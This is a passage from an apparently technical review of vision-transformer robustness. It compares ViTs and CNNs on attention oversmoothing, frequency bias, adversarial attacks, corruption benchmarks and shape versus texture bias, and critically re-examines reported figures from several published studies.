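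Attention doesn't have to average over neighbours, though. For example, the scores might pair the first patch with the third and the second with the fourth, so that each patch puts 0.45 on itself, 0.45 on its partner and 0.05 on each of the others. Values of 9, 1, 7 and 3 then become 7.4, 2.6, 7.4 and 2.6. The rapid alternation between patches keeps 80% of its strength, while a slower wave, which raised the outer two patches by 1 and lowered the inner two by 1, disappears. An ordinary blur would have weakened the alternation most. Attention removes differences between patches that it treats as similar, and those differences may be coarse or fine.

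### What repetition does

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, proved a general version of this result. They wanted to explain why ViTs stop improving when they get very deep. Take one channel *z*, with one value per patch, and split it into its mean, DC[*z*], and everything left after subtracting the mean, HC[*z*]. For any matrix *A* of softmax weights,

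$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\lVert \mathrm{HC}[A^{t}z]\rVert}{\lVert \mathrm{DC}[A^{t}z]\rVert}=0$$

where *t* counts how often the same attention step repeats. All entries of *A* are positive and each row adds up to one, so *A* leaves a constant signal unchanged. In the language of linear algebra, the constant signal is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a classical result on positive matrices, every other eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in absolute value. Each step therefore shrinks all the other components until only a constant remains (and the ratio goes to zero as long as that constant isn't zero itself). In the first four-patch example the other eigenvalues are all 0.2, which is why every deviation fell to a fifth.

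A real network has a different attention matrix in every layer. Wang and colleagues showed that the product of these matrices also has positive entries and rows that sum to one. This proves only that running the whole stack repeatedly would flatten the signal, and a network runs its stack once. A simple bound gives a partial result for a single pass. If all the attention scores in a layer lie between −α and α, the layer narrows the range of values to at most 1 − e<sup>−2α</sup> of its previous width. That is 86% for α = 1 but 99.8% for α = 3, so the bound is nearly useless when attention is sharp.

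Two features of the theorem limit what it can explain. "High frequency" here means everything except the mean, so a broad gradient across the picture counts as high frequency just as a checkerboard does. Wang and colleagues proved that patches become alike, which was the problem they cared about, and they did not prove that fine detail disappears before coarse structure. The theorem also leaves out the value matrix *W<sub>V</sub>*, which mixes channels and could weaken the mean more than the rest. Their bound for a single layer does include it:

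$$\lVert \mathrm{HC}[\mathrm{SA}(X)]\rVert_F \le \sqrt{\frac{n e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}}\;\lVert W_V\rVert_2\,\lVert \mathrm{HC}[X]\rVert_F$$

Here *n* is the number of patches. The square root equals 1 when all scores are zero and approaches √*n*, which is 14 for 196 patches, when attention is very sharp. Since the square root never falls below 1, the bound guarantees smoothing only if the value matrix shrinks vectors by itself.

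### Shortcuts and feed-forward layers

A shortcut in each transformer layer adds the layer's input back to the output of attention. In the first four-patch example, this gives 14.8, 5.2, 12.4 and 7.6. The patches now differ by more than they did at the start, but the mean has doubled to 10. The largest deviation is therefore 48% of the mean, compared with 80% before the layer and 16% without the shortcut, so the shortcut slows the smoothing but does not reverse it. In Wang and colleagues' bound, the shortcut adds 1 to the factor, which takes it above 1, so the bound no longer guarantees that the high-frequency part shrinks.

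The feed-forward network processes each patch separately, so it can't average across patches, but it can stretch or shrink the difference between two patches. Wang and colleagues concluded that multiple heads, shortcuts and feed-forward layers amplify low and high frequencies alike and so only delay the smoothing. Their bounds don't establish this, because they limit only the high-frequency part and not the mean. A nonlinear function could well enlarge the differences between patches while barely changing the mean.

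Two methods, AttnScale and FeatScale, try to undo the smoothing. AttnScale splits each attention matrix into a uniform average and a remainder, and learns how strongly to weight the remainder. FeatScale learns separate scaling factors for the mean and the remainder of each attention output. With the training recipe unchanged, AttnScale raised the ImageNet accuracy of DeiT-S from 79.8% to 80.7%, and FeatScale raised it to 80.9%. A normally trained DeiT-S therefore appears to smooth more than is best for its accuracy.

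### Spectra of trained networks

The proof does not show what whole layers do after training. Park and Kim (2022) measured this in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* by applying the Fourier transform to the feature maps of a ViT and a ResNet and subtracting the log amplitude at frequency zero from that at the highest frequency. A layer that lowers this difference acts as a low-pass filter in the ordinary sense.

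In the ViT, attention layers almost always lowered the high-frequency amplitude and feed-forward layers raised it, as did the ResNet's convolutions. The ViT therefore alternates between low-pass and high-pass steps, which contradicts the idea that feed-forward layers treat all frequencies alike. The variance between positions in the feature maps also fell after attention and rose after convolutions and feed-forward layers.

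The first few attention layers were an exception, because they amplified high frequencies as convolutions do. Park and Kim read this as an argument for hybrid networks, with convolutions early and attention late. The exception also matters for robustness, since any change to the pixels passes through the early layers first, and attention did not filter out high frequencies there.

Park and Kim trained the ViT and the ResNet from scratch with the same DeiT-style recipe, so the difference in spectra can't come from stronger augmentation for the ViT. They mainly compared the Tiny ViT, which has about 6 million parameters, with a ResNet-50, which has 25 million, and matched the two by training speed rather than size (434 and 320 images per second on CIFAR-100). In the filtering test by Bai, Yuan and colleagues, the ViT was much the larger network. Both comparisons pointed the same way, so size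 is unlikely to explain the result.

Park and Kim found that attention generally lowered high-frequency amplitude not only in the plain ViT but also in Swin and in PiT, a ViT with stages of shrinking resolution, although for ImageNet they took Swin and PiT from released checkpoints. Shao and colleagues had found Swin-S less robust under AutoAttack than an 18-layer ResNet, so a network can evidently contain low-pass attention layers and still be fragile.

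### Smooth features and fine pixels

Park and Kim's spectra describe maps of patches, whereas the frequency explanation is about pixels. A ViT with 16-pixel patches has a grid of 14×14 tokens. The finest pattern this grid can represent alternates between neighbouring patches, so it repeats every 32 pixels. Attention on the grid can therefore smooth only patterns that repeat every 32 pixels or more, while Shao and colleagues' filter counted patterns as high frequency if they repeated in fewer than 14 pixels.

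A token's channels encode detail finer than the patch. If one-pixel stripes cover the whole image, every patch holds the same 768 numbers and produces the same token, apart from its position vector. In Wang and colleagues' terms, these tokens have a mean but no high-frequency component, and attention passes them on intact. Attention weakens a feature computed from fine detail only to the extent that the feature varies from patch to patch.

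Showing that ViTs rely less on fine detail therefore requires experiments on images. Park and Kim added random noise to clean test images, limiting the noise to a narrow band of frequencies a tenth as wide as the range from zero to the maximum, and measured the loss of accuracy. High-frequency noise did the most harm to the ResNet and low-frequency noise to the ViT, though they reported this as curves without exact figures. Together with the filtered photographs of Bai, Yuan and colleagues, this result makes a reasonable case that the two architectures still use different frequencies after similar training.

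The size of the difference depends on training, however. Bai, Yuan and colleagues found that a ViT-B used high frequencies better after pretraining on ImageNet-22k or on SimMIM, a self-supervised task in which the network fills in hidden parts of an image. ViT-B also improved more on high-pass images when its teacher network was a CNN than when it was the transformer Swin-B, and its overall accuracy rose by 0.8 points more. A released ViT checkpoint may therefore have much less of the supposed bias than a ViT trained from scratch on ImageNet.

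### Random noise and chosen noise

The averaging in attention is a plausible reason to expect some robustness. If random noise adds an independent error of the same typical size to each of 196 tokens, their plain average has an error 14 times smaller. This fits Park and Kim's noise test. They also restricted a ViT's attention to small neighbourhoods on CIFAR-100, and it was clearly more robust to common corruptions with 5×5 neighbourhoods than with 3×3, although the two had similar error rates on clean images. They cite their earlier finding that a fixed blur inside a CNN made it more robust to corruptions and attacks, which is closer to a causal test than any comparison of a ViT with a ResNet.

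An adversarial attack chooses its errors instead of adding independent ones, and if it pushes all 196 tokens in the same direction, averaging them leaves the error at full size. Robustness to random high-frequency noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attack, and the frequency explanation most needs support for the inference from one to the other.

An attack can also alter the averaging, because the attention weights depend on the image. Kim and colleagues attacked the phase and magnitude of an image's Fourier waves, which made transformers look weaker than CNNs. They compared DeiT-S's attention maps before and after their attacks. At about 50 decibels, where the damage is hard to see, the correlation between the two maps was 0.873 for the magnitude attack, 0.886 for the phase attack and 0.918 for the pixel attack. They suggested that the shift in attention explains why the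 phase attack works so well. The figures don't quite fit that explanation, since the magnitude attack shifted attention most but was mostly weaker than the phase attack.

The main comparison showed similar trends when repeated with networks pretrained only on the standard ImageNet set, so extra data doesn't explain the transformers' weakness to phase and magnitude changes. The training recipes still differed in other ways. Larger networks resisted all three attacks better than smaller ones of the same family, with ViT-L ahead of ViT-B and ResNet-152 ahead of ResNet-50, which is another reason to match sizes before drawing conclusions about attention.

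Kim and colleagues also proposed an explanation for the ViT's resistance to pixel attacks that doesn't involve smoothing. They added a finished attack to the image in tiny steps, from zero to full strength, and recorded the direction in which the network's final features moved at each step. If the network responded linearly, the features would move in a straight line. For ViT-B and Swin-B, the pixel attack produced sharp turns, while the phase attack produced a nearly straight path. On this account, gradient attacks on pixels do poorly because the gradient at one point is a bad predictor of how the network responds a little further on. Kim and colleagues showed these paths only for transformers, so the test can't establish that CNNs respond more linearly.

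Their evidence that phase matters more than magnitude is uneven. The test that combined the phases of one picture with the magnitudes of another is informative. They also cut all the magnitudes by 90% and found that ViT-B still classified 85.6% of the pictures correctly. But multiplying every magnitude by 0.1 is the same as multiplying every pixel by 0.1, so this test measured only how well the network classifies very dark pictures.

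### Where the harm sits in ViTs

In 2025, Chen and colleagues located the harm that adversarial attacks do to ViTs in the low and middle frequencies. The pattern held for FGSM, PGD, the C&W attack and AutoAttack, so it doesn't depend on one method's tendency to produce fine-grained noise. This is evidence against the idea that relying on low frequencies protects a ViT, since an attacker would then have difficulty doing harm there.

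This makes the ViT harder to defend in one respect. Blurring an attacked picture restores part of a standard CNN's accuracy, but a blur can't remove the frequencies that harm a ViT without also removing what the network needs to recognise the object. Chen and colleagues suggested filtering to make CNNs less vulnerable. That advice assumes the attacker doesn't know about the filter, since one who did could confine the attack to frequencies that pass through it.

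Some of the accuracy lost on blurred pictures may come from their being unfamiliar to the network. Chen and colleagues handled this problem by swapping frequencies instead of deleting them. They kept the attacked picture's frequencies up to a cut-off and took the rest from the clean picture, so the result always had a full spectrum. In both a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-18, accuracy fell gradually from its clean level to its level under the full attack as they raised the cut-off. For ViTs there is only the blurring experiment, which at least compares clean and attacked pictures that are equally blurred.

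### Training a ViT to use fine detail

Bai, Yuan and colleagues approached the matter from the side of accuracy. They regarded a ViT's weak use of high frequencies as a defect and designed a training method, HAT, to correct it. During the first 200 of 300 passes over ImageNet, HAT adds small adversarial changes to the training images and trains on the clean and altered versions together. The last 100 passes use ordinary images. With *f* standing for the network's output, the objective for each image is

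$$L(x,y)+\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big(\alpha L(x+\delta,y)+\beta L_{kl}(f(x+\delta),f(x))\Big)$$

The term *L<sub>kl</sub>* penalises differences between the network's outputs on the clean and the altered image. The experiments used an ε of 2/255, an α of 3 and a β of 0.01, with three steps of PGD to find δ. Unlike the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, HAT keeps the loss on clean images in the objective and aims to improve accuracy on unattacked images.

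ViT-B reached 82.0% accuracy with normal training, 81.9% when HAT's adversarial changes were confined to low frequencies, 83.0% when they were confined to high frequencies, and 83.2% when they were unrestricted. HAT uses the unrestricted version because adversarial changes already concentrate in the high frequencies. With three steps, it takes about 2.3 times as much computation as normal training. Giving the baseline the same amount of computation, by training it for 690 passes through the data, raised its accuracy only to 82.4%.

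The networks also did better on images that differ from the training set:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 72.2% | 70.0 | 7.7% | 31.9% | 19.8% | 9.5% |
| ViT-T with HAT | 73.3% | 66.8 | 7.3% | 35.8% | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| ViT-B | 82.0% | 46.4 | 25.3% | 49.6% | 36.1% | 21.8% |
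| ViT-B with HAT | 83.2% | 42.2 | 30.6% | 51.3% | 38.5% | 24.7% |
| Swin-B | 83.5% | 51.7 | 35.8% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 15.7% |
| Swin-B with HAT | 84.0% | 46.9 | 40.0% | 49.0% | 36.4% | 16.4% |

Higher clean accuracy accounts for only part of each gain. In relative terms, HAT cut Swin-B's error on clean images by 3% and its corruption error by 9%.

Results from the untreated networks partly support the frequency explanation. Swin-B uses high frequencies more than ViT-B does. It is more accurate on clean images, but it has a higher corruption error and does worse on stylised images, sketches and renditions. However, Swin-B does better on ImageNet-A, and the two networks had different training recipes.

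HAT counts against a simple version of the explanation. In filtering tests, ViT-B was better at using high frequencies after high-frequency training, and the networks trained with HAT also became more robust to corruptions. Bai, Yuan and colleagues also added waves of noise to the test images, one frequency at a time, and mapped the error rate. The ordinary ViT-B was highly sensitive to high-frequency waves, and HAT reduced this sensitivity. A network can thus be poor at using a band of frequencies and still be easily disturbed by noise in it. This doesn't contradict Park and Kim's finding that a ViT suffers less from such noise than a ResNet does, because Bai, Yuan and colleagues did not map a ResNet for comparison.

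HAT isn't specific to attention either. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 79.8% to 80.2%, a smaller gain than for the ViTs. Bai, Yuan and colleagues did not run adversarial attacks on the trained networks, so their robustness results cover only out-of-distribution data.

HAT trains a network to withstand altered images and to use fine detail at the same time, so it can't separate the two effects. AttnScale would allow a more direct test, because it adds fewer than 100 parameters to a 12-layer DeiT-S, and these control how strongly each layer smooths. DeiT-S could be trained with and without AttnScale on the same data and with the same recipe. If smoothing protects a network against attacks, the version with AttnScale should have lower robust accuracy when its learned parameters weaken the smoothing.

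## Corruption robustness and texture bias in the 2021 tests

The 2021 case for ViTs rested on both attacks and images that no attacker had altered, such as noisy photographs, paintings and objects in odd settings. The usual explanation for the results on unattacked images was texture, an idea that goes back to a study of CNNs by Geirhos and colleagues. They combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 pictures of textures to make 1,280 cue-conflict images. People had an average shape bias of 96% on these images, far above that of the CNNs.

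Geirhos and colleagues then trained a CNN on the repainted pictures of Stylized-ImageNet. The network's shape bias rose almost to the human level, and it performed better on distortions absent from its training. They argued that increasing shape bias improves robustness.

The texture explanation for the robustness of ViTs holds only if attention gives a network more shape bias than convolution does and shape bias makes networks robust. Most of the 2021 studies measured shape bias and robustness in released networks, which is weak evidence for either claim.

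### The effect of pretraining data

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared released ViTs and ResNets with 23 to 965 million parameters. Some were trained only on ImageNet, and others were pretrained on ImageNet-21k or JFT. The ResNets came from the BiT family, in which "101x3" means 101 layers with three times the usual number of channels. ViT-L/16 (307 million parameters) and ResNet-101x3 (401 million) are fairly close in size. The table gives their accuracy, including on ImageNet-C, so higher is better throughout.

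| Pretraining data | Network | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | ViT-L/16 | 76.5% | 49.3% | 17.9% | 6.7% |
| ImageNet only | ResNet-101x3 | 80.3% | 53.4% | 24.5% | 9.1% |
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-L/16 | 85.1% | 70.0% | 40.6% | 28.1% |
| ImageNet-21k | ResNet-101x3 | 84.5% | 63.1% | 35.9% | 25.0% |
| JFT | ViT-L/16 | 87.1% | 76.1% | 65.3% | 44.0% |
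| JFT | ResNet-101x3 | 86.3% | 69.2% | 62.6% | 40.2% |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the CNN did better on every benchmark, and with more data the ViT did. The best evidence here for an effect of architecture comes from ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50x3, which had almost equal clean accuracy after pretraining on ImageNet-21k (84.0% and 84.1%). The ViT scored 65.8% on ImageNet-C and the ResNet 59.9%, although the ResNet has more than twice the parameters. Data and size can't explain that gap, but the two families also differed in optimizer and regularisation. The ViT's lead also didn't extend to every benchmark. After pretraining on JFT, the same ResNet beat ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-A (31.2% to 25.5%) and ImageNet-R (55.4% to 53.0%).

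Pretraining affected robustness to attacks differently. Bhojanapalli and colleagues attacked 1,000 images with eight steps of PGD at a radius of one grey level. When trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-L/16 kept 13.0% accuracy and ResNet-101x3 kept 7.3%. After pretraining on JFT, they kept 19.7% and 19.5%. Pretraining on JFT therefore removed the large ViT's lead against attacks, although it moved the model from behind to ahead on corrupted images. No single property of attention, such as a preference for low frequencies or for shape, easily explains both results. Shao and colleagues had reported that pretraining on more data made no significant difference to adversarial robustness, but they compared different checkpoints at a smaller radius.

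### A factor of 4.3 on ImageNet-A

Paul and Chen found a larger gap in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*. They also compared ViTs with BiT networks, because both families were trained on large datasets with similar schedules. They reported that ViT-L/16 reached 28.1% accuracy on ImageNet-A, 4.3 times that of a BiT network of comparable size, which implies about 6.5% for the CNN.

The factor of 4.3 doesn't match the scores in their appendix. Going by the gains listed there, the BiT network they named, with 388 million parameters, scored 10.4%, and a BiT network with 45 million parameters scored 6.4%. The factor therefore seems to compare the ViT, which has 305 million parameters, with the smaller BiT, which is about a seventh of its size. Against the larger BiT, the factor is 2.7.

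Even that is probably too high. On ImageNet-A, the ViT scores from Bhojanapalli and colleagues and from Paul and Chen agree to within 0.02 points. For the large ResNet with the same pretraining data, Bhojanapalli and colleagues report 25.0% and Paul and Chen report 10.4%, and neither group explains the difference. One possible cause is the size of the input images, since Bhojanapalli and colleagues resized every picture to the dimensions each network expected. If their figure is right, the ViT's lead is about three points.

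Changing the training data while keeping the architecture had a much larger effect. Paul and Chen found that a ViT-B/16 scored 8.6% on ImageNet-A after training on ImageNet alone and 21.7% after pretraining on ImageNet-21k. They also credited attention, because CNNs with added attention modules mostly beat a plain ResNet-50, which scored 2.1%. But ImageNet-A puts a ResNet-50 at a disadvantage by design, and Paul and Chen acknowledged that their networks were trained differently.

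### Noise and the frequency explanation

ImageNet-C can also test the frequency explanation, because its corruptions affect different frequencies. Random pixel noise contains a lot of high-frequency detail, so a network that relies less on high frequencies should tolerate it well. Paul and Chen summarised their results as showing that ViTs did better on every corruption except contrast, but the scores they reported at the highest severity are more mixed. The two networks in this table have the same clean accuracy, about 84%, and both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

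| Corruption, highest severity | ViT-B/16 | BiT-50x3 (CNN) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.3% | 36.0% |
| Reduced contrast | 12.9% | 21.4% |
| JPEG compression | 57.5% | 57.4% |
| Fog | 42.1% | 31.9% |
| Motion blur | 43.4% | 30.4% |
| Snow | 46.1% | 30.7% |
| Elastic distortion | 41.9% | 22.4% |

The ViT did much worse on noise, where even the smallest BiT, with 26 million parameters, beat it with 26.3%. The ViT's lead on blur fits the frequency explanation, but snow and warping have no obvious connection with it. The larger ViT-L/16 reached 39.1% on Gaussian noise, ahead of every BiT, so size matters here too. In Park and Kim's noise test, the ResNet lost more accuracy than the ViT, but BiT is a CNN trained on far more data than that ResNet.

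A second test in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* also indicates that ResNet-50's sensitivity to high frequencies is a poor guide to what convolution does in general. Paul and Chen added single waves of every frequency to 1,000 pictures and recorded the error rate for each wave. The median over all waves was 40.4% for ResNet-50, 16.4% for a large BiT and 7.6% for ViT-L/16. (The ViT's figure is lower than its error on clean ImageNet pictures, about 15%, so these rates probably don't count mistakes the models also make on clean pictures.) BiT, which has no attention, closed nearly three quarters of the gap between ResNet-50 and ViT-L/16. Paul and Chen suggested that this was due to its extra pretraining data and greater width.

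### Shape accuracy and patch size

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also tested their networks on the cue-conflict images. They reported shape accuracy, the share of all images that a network classifies by shape, rather than shape bias. Most ViTs scored higher than ResNets of similar size and pretraining. After pretraining on JFT, for example, ViT-L/16 scored 53.7% and ResNet-101x3 scored 48.1%.

The other results do not fit the texture explanation well. ViTs with larger patches had higher shape accuracy but were less robust. After pre-training on JFT, ViT-L/32 scored 61.9% on the cue-conflict images, eight points more than ViT-L/16. But it scored 70.9% on ImageNet-C and 22.8% on ImageNet-A, while ViT-L/16 scored 76.1% and 44.0%. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggested that a larger patch preserves more of an object's shape.

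Pretraining data also had a strong effect on CNNs. The shape accuracy of ResNet-101x1 rose from 24.5% with ImageNet alone to 35.5% with ImageNet-21k and 46.6% with JFT. The highest score of any network was 67.4%, from a CNN with 965 million parameters, ResNet-152x4 pretrained on JFT, so attention is evidently not necessary for classifying by shape.

### Shape bias in released networks

Three other groups measured shape bias directly. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, compared four ViTs with the CNN BiT-50x1 and found more shape bias in the ViTs. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which removes training data as a confound, but model size remains one because BiT-50x1 has 26 million parameters and the smallest ViT has 87 million.

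Tuli and colleagues then fine-tuned ViT-B/32 and the BiT CNN on pictures altered by rotation, masking, edge filtering, blur, colour distortion and noise. Shape bias rose in both networks, while ImageNet accuracy fell slightly, and more for the CNN. The two networks had different learning rates and training lengths, so the sizes of these changes aren't directly comparable. After fine-tuning, the CNN had more shape bias, but its pattern of mistakes was less like the human one, so shape bias captures only part of what makes a network see as people do.

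*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) compares two models closer in size, DeiT-S and ResNet-50, both trained only on ImageNet. DeiT-S had the higher shape bias. The main remaining confound is the training recipe, which is a large one because DeiT's recipe uses much heavier augmentation.

The largest gap in the 2021 occlusion tests was between the same two models. When Naseer and colleagues blacked out a random half of each image's patches, DeiT-S still classified 70% of the images correctly and ResNet-50 0.1%. The blacked-out squares matched DeiT's patch grid, so each token was either intact or blank, while ResNet's filters crossed dozens of artificial edges. DeiT's training augmentations had also exposed it to images with missing regions. When Paul and Chen masked half of each image with randomly placed squares, ViT-L/16 was 60% accurate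 and a large BiT 52%.

*Exploring Corruption Robustness* (Morrison, Gilby and colleagues, 2021) covered the widest range of designs, with twenty released networks. It measures corruption error as the plain error rate on ImageNet-C at severities 2 and 5, without the usual division by AlexNet's errors.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Shape bias | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (CNN) | 61 | 29.8% | 83.2% |
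| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 26 | 26.2% | 65.5% |
| MLP-Mixer, Large | 208 | 38.6% | 69.7% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 5 | 29.4% | 60.1% |
| DeiT-S | 22 | 38.3% | 47.8% |
| DeiT-B | 86 | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| ViT-B | 86 | 49.1% | 58.6% |
| ViT-L | 304 | 55.4% | 49.0% |
| Swin, Tiny | 28 | 25.2% | 50.7% |

Morrison and colleagues highlighted DeiT-Tiny, which has more shape bias than ResNet-50 with a fifth of the parameters. The difference is about three points, and AlexNet scored higher than DeiT-Tiny. The smallest Swin scored lower than ResNet-50. ViT-L has the highest shape bias but is twelve times the size of ResNet-50. MLP-Mixer has no attention but as much shape bias as DeiT-S, so attention can't be the only source of shape bias.

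They concluded that networks with more shape bias are generally more robust to corruption. Their figures give a rank correlation of about −0.48 between shape bias and corruption error over the twenty networks, where −1 would mean perfectly opposite rankings. Among the fourteen transformers alone it is about −0.29. Clean accuracy predicts corruption error far better, with the two producing almost exactly the same ranking of the networks (a correlation of 0.97). ViT-B has more shape bias than DeiT-B, but its corruption error is 16 points higher. The two have the same architecture, so the difference in robustness comes from their training.

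### Training for shape

Raising shape bias did not make DeiT-S more robust to corruption. Naseer and colleagues trained it on Stylized-ImageNet and reached a shape bias of 93%, close to the human 96%, but its mean corruption error was 84.0, against 54.6 for the normal DeiT-S. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was only 52.5%. Part of that loss came from leaving out augmentation, label smoothing and Mixup, which they did because these techniques made training on stylised pictures unstable.

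In the same comparison, a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary images had a corruption error of 76.7, and one trained on stylised images had 77.3, so the additional shape bias did not improve corruption robustness. Without augmentation, the stylised DeiT-S also made more errors than the stylised ResNet-50, even though it had more shape bias. Both stylised networks were more vulnerable to adversarial attacks than their normally trained versions.

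An earlier experiment on CNNs, which Morrison and colleagues describe, suggests why Geirhos and colleagues saw an improvement. Mummadi and colleagues trained some CNNs on ordinary pictures plus edge maps and others on ordinary pictures plus stylised ones. The CNNs trained with edge maps had the most shape bias, but those trained with stylised pictures were the most robust to corruption. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the stylised pictures improved robustness directly and that the rise in shape bias was a separate effect.

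Naseer and colleagues also built a ViT with both a shape bias and a texture bias. They added a "shape token" beside the class token and trained it to match the predictions of a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, while the class token learned the ordinary labels. Both tokens pass through the same layers and attend to the same patches. In DeiT-S, the class token reached 75.3% accuracy with a shape bias of 39%, and the shape token reached 67.7% with a shape bias of 47%. The two tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.68 (1 would mean that they point in the same direction), compared with 0.94 for the class token and the usual distillation token of DeiT-S. A single set of attention layers can therefore support a stronger or weaker shape bias, depending on how each token is trained. Naseer and colleagues considered this hard to achieve with a CNN. The natural test would be a CNN with two output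 layers and two teachers.

### How augmentation changes texture bias

Two years before these comparisons, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, had shown how far training alone can move texture bias. They first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on images with conflicting shapes and textures, and both learned to classify by shape about as easily as by texture. The preference for texture therefore had to come from ImageNet training. They then changed the augmentation of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

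| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Centre crops instead | 28.4% | 70.7% |
| Random crops with blur | 25.2% | 75.8% |
| Random crops with colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Random crops with noise | 30.7% | 75.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise together | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| The same, with crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
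| The same, with stronger augmentation and longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Standard random cropping enlarges a piece of the picture that may cover as little as 8% of it. The crop often shows an animal's fur but not its outline, which makes texture a more reliable clue to the label. Colour distortion, blur and noise favour shape instead, because they degrade texture but preserve outlines. The final network also did better on sketches (30.5% against 22.4%) and on Stylized-ImageNet (14.9% against 7.7%). Those test sets remove texture, so this gain is weak evidence of robustness to fog or camera noise.

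None of this depends on attention. A ViT trained with strong changes of colour and contrast will learn to rely less on texture, just as a CNN does. The effects are large enough to account for most of the reported gaps. Colour distortion, blur and noise together added 16.6 points to ResNet-50's shape bias, more than the 12-point gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 in Morrison and colleagues' results. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with labels, using the heavier augmentation and longer schedule of the self-supervised method SimCLR, and it reached a shape bias of 40.4% and an accuracy of 76.3%. This matches the shape bias of DeiT-S with no loss of accuracy.

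These studies did not measure how DeiT's own augmentations affect its shape bias, and the direction of the effect isn't obvious for all of them. RandAugment's contrast changes should favour shape. CutMix may favour texture, since a pasted rectangle keeps an object's surface pattern but loses the object's outline.

Ordinary variation between training runs is also a problem. The standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 19.5% in Hermann and colleagues' main experiments and 26.2% in Morrison and colleagues'. This gap between two networks of the same design is twice the gap between DeiT-Tiny and ResNet-50. Hermann and colleagues also found that higher learning rates and stronger weight decay increased a ResNet-50's shape bias, and DeiT's training recipe differs from the old ResNet recipe in both.

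Their closest test of attention itself used a ResNet-50 with every convolution replaced by attention over 7×7 neighbourhoods. Trained with the same settings, the attention version had a shape bias of 20.2% and the ordinary one 23.2%. Replacing convolution with local attention did not by itself reduce texture bias, but a ViT's attention covers the whole image, and that could still have an effect.

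### One architecture, 48 ways of training

The 2021 tests compared architectures without holding training fixed. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, kept the architecture fixed and varied the training. They collected 48 ResNet-50s trained on no data beyond ImageNet, using methods that included augmentation, stylised pictures, adversarial training, self-supervised learning and newer training recipes. They ran every benchmark on one system with one processing pipeline.

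For each network, they measured shape bias and two frequency biases. The low-frequency bias is accuracy on low-pass-filtered images divided by accuracy on clean ones, averaged over four cut-offs. The high-frequency bias is calculated the same way from high-pass-filtered images. They then computed rank correlations between these biases and accuracy on ordinary test sets, corrupted and hard images, drawings and stylised images, and images attacked with PGD.

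No single bias predicted performance on every benchmark. Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ordinary images, and only strongly texture-biased networks improved much on ImageNet-A. But the most texture-biased network, with a shape bias of 0.13, did 10.4% worse on ImageNet-A than the best one, which had a shape bias of 0.17. The adversarially trained networks often followed a different trend from the rest, so a correlation found within one group could vanish or reverse in the other. Many correlations that earlier studies had reported across architectures no longer held when the architecture was fixed.

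Gavrikov and Keuper found what they called a surprising correlation between high-frequency bias and generalisation. The frequency explanation predicts the opposite, at least if it is meant to cover corrupted and unusual images. Their finding agrees with the HAT experiments, in which ViTs that learned to use high frequencies also made fewer errors on corrupted images.

These are correlations among ResNet-50s, and an unmeasured feature of the training may have produced some of them. They weaken the claim that shape bias or a preference for low frequencies makes a network robust. They don't settle whether a ViT would still have more shape bias than a CNN after the same training.

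## ResNet-50 against DeiT-S with training aligned

Most of the 2021 studies compared networks that other groups had already trained in different ways. Bai and colleagues (a different team from Bai, Yuan and colleagues, who designed HAT) trained both networks themselves, using DeiT-S, with about 22 million parameters, and ResNet-50, with about 25 million. Each network was trained for 100 passes over ImageNet and no other data. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs was nearly equal, at 76.8% for DeiT-S and 76.9% for ResNet-50.

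DeiT normally trains for 300 epochs. For the shorter run, Bai and colleagues dropped random erasing, stochastic depth and repeated augmentation, which they expected to over-regularise the network. They kept RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix because DeiT-S overfits without them and loses much of its accuracy. They trained ResNet-50 with a conventional CNN recipe.

| | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
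| Data and length | ImageNet, 100 passes | ImageNet, 100 passes |
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.1, divided by 10 after passes 30, 60 and 90 | 0.0005, cosine decay |
| Strong augmentation | none | RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix |
| Activation function | ReLU | GELU |
| Clean accuracy | 76.9% | 76.8% |

This starting point matches model size, data, training length and clean accuracy, but not optimizer, schedule or augmentation. Bai and colleagues then tried to remove the remaining differences separately for each kind of robustness, so each test used a different ResNet-50.

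### Attacks on ordinarily trained networks

At a radius of 0.001, AutoAttack left ResNet-50 with 17.8% accuracy and DeiT-S with 22.1%. At 4/255, both fell to 0%. The transformer's lead of about 4 points at 0.001 is much smaller than the 35 points between the public checkpoints of a ViT-S/16 and a ResNet-50 variant that Shao and colleagues had attacked at that radius.

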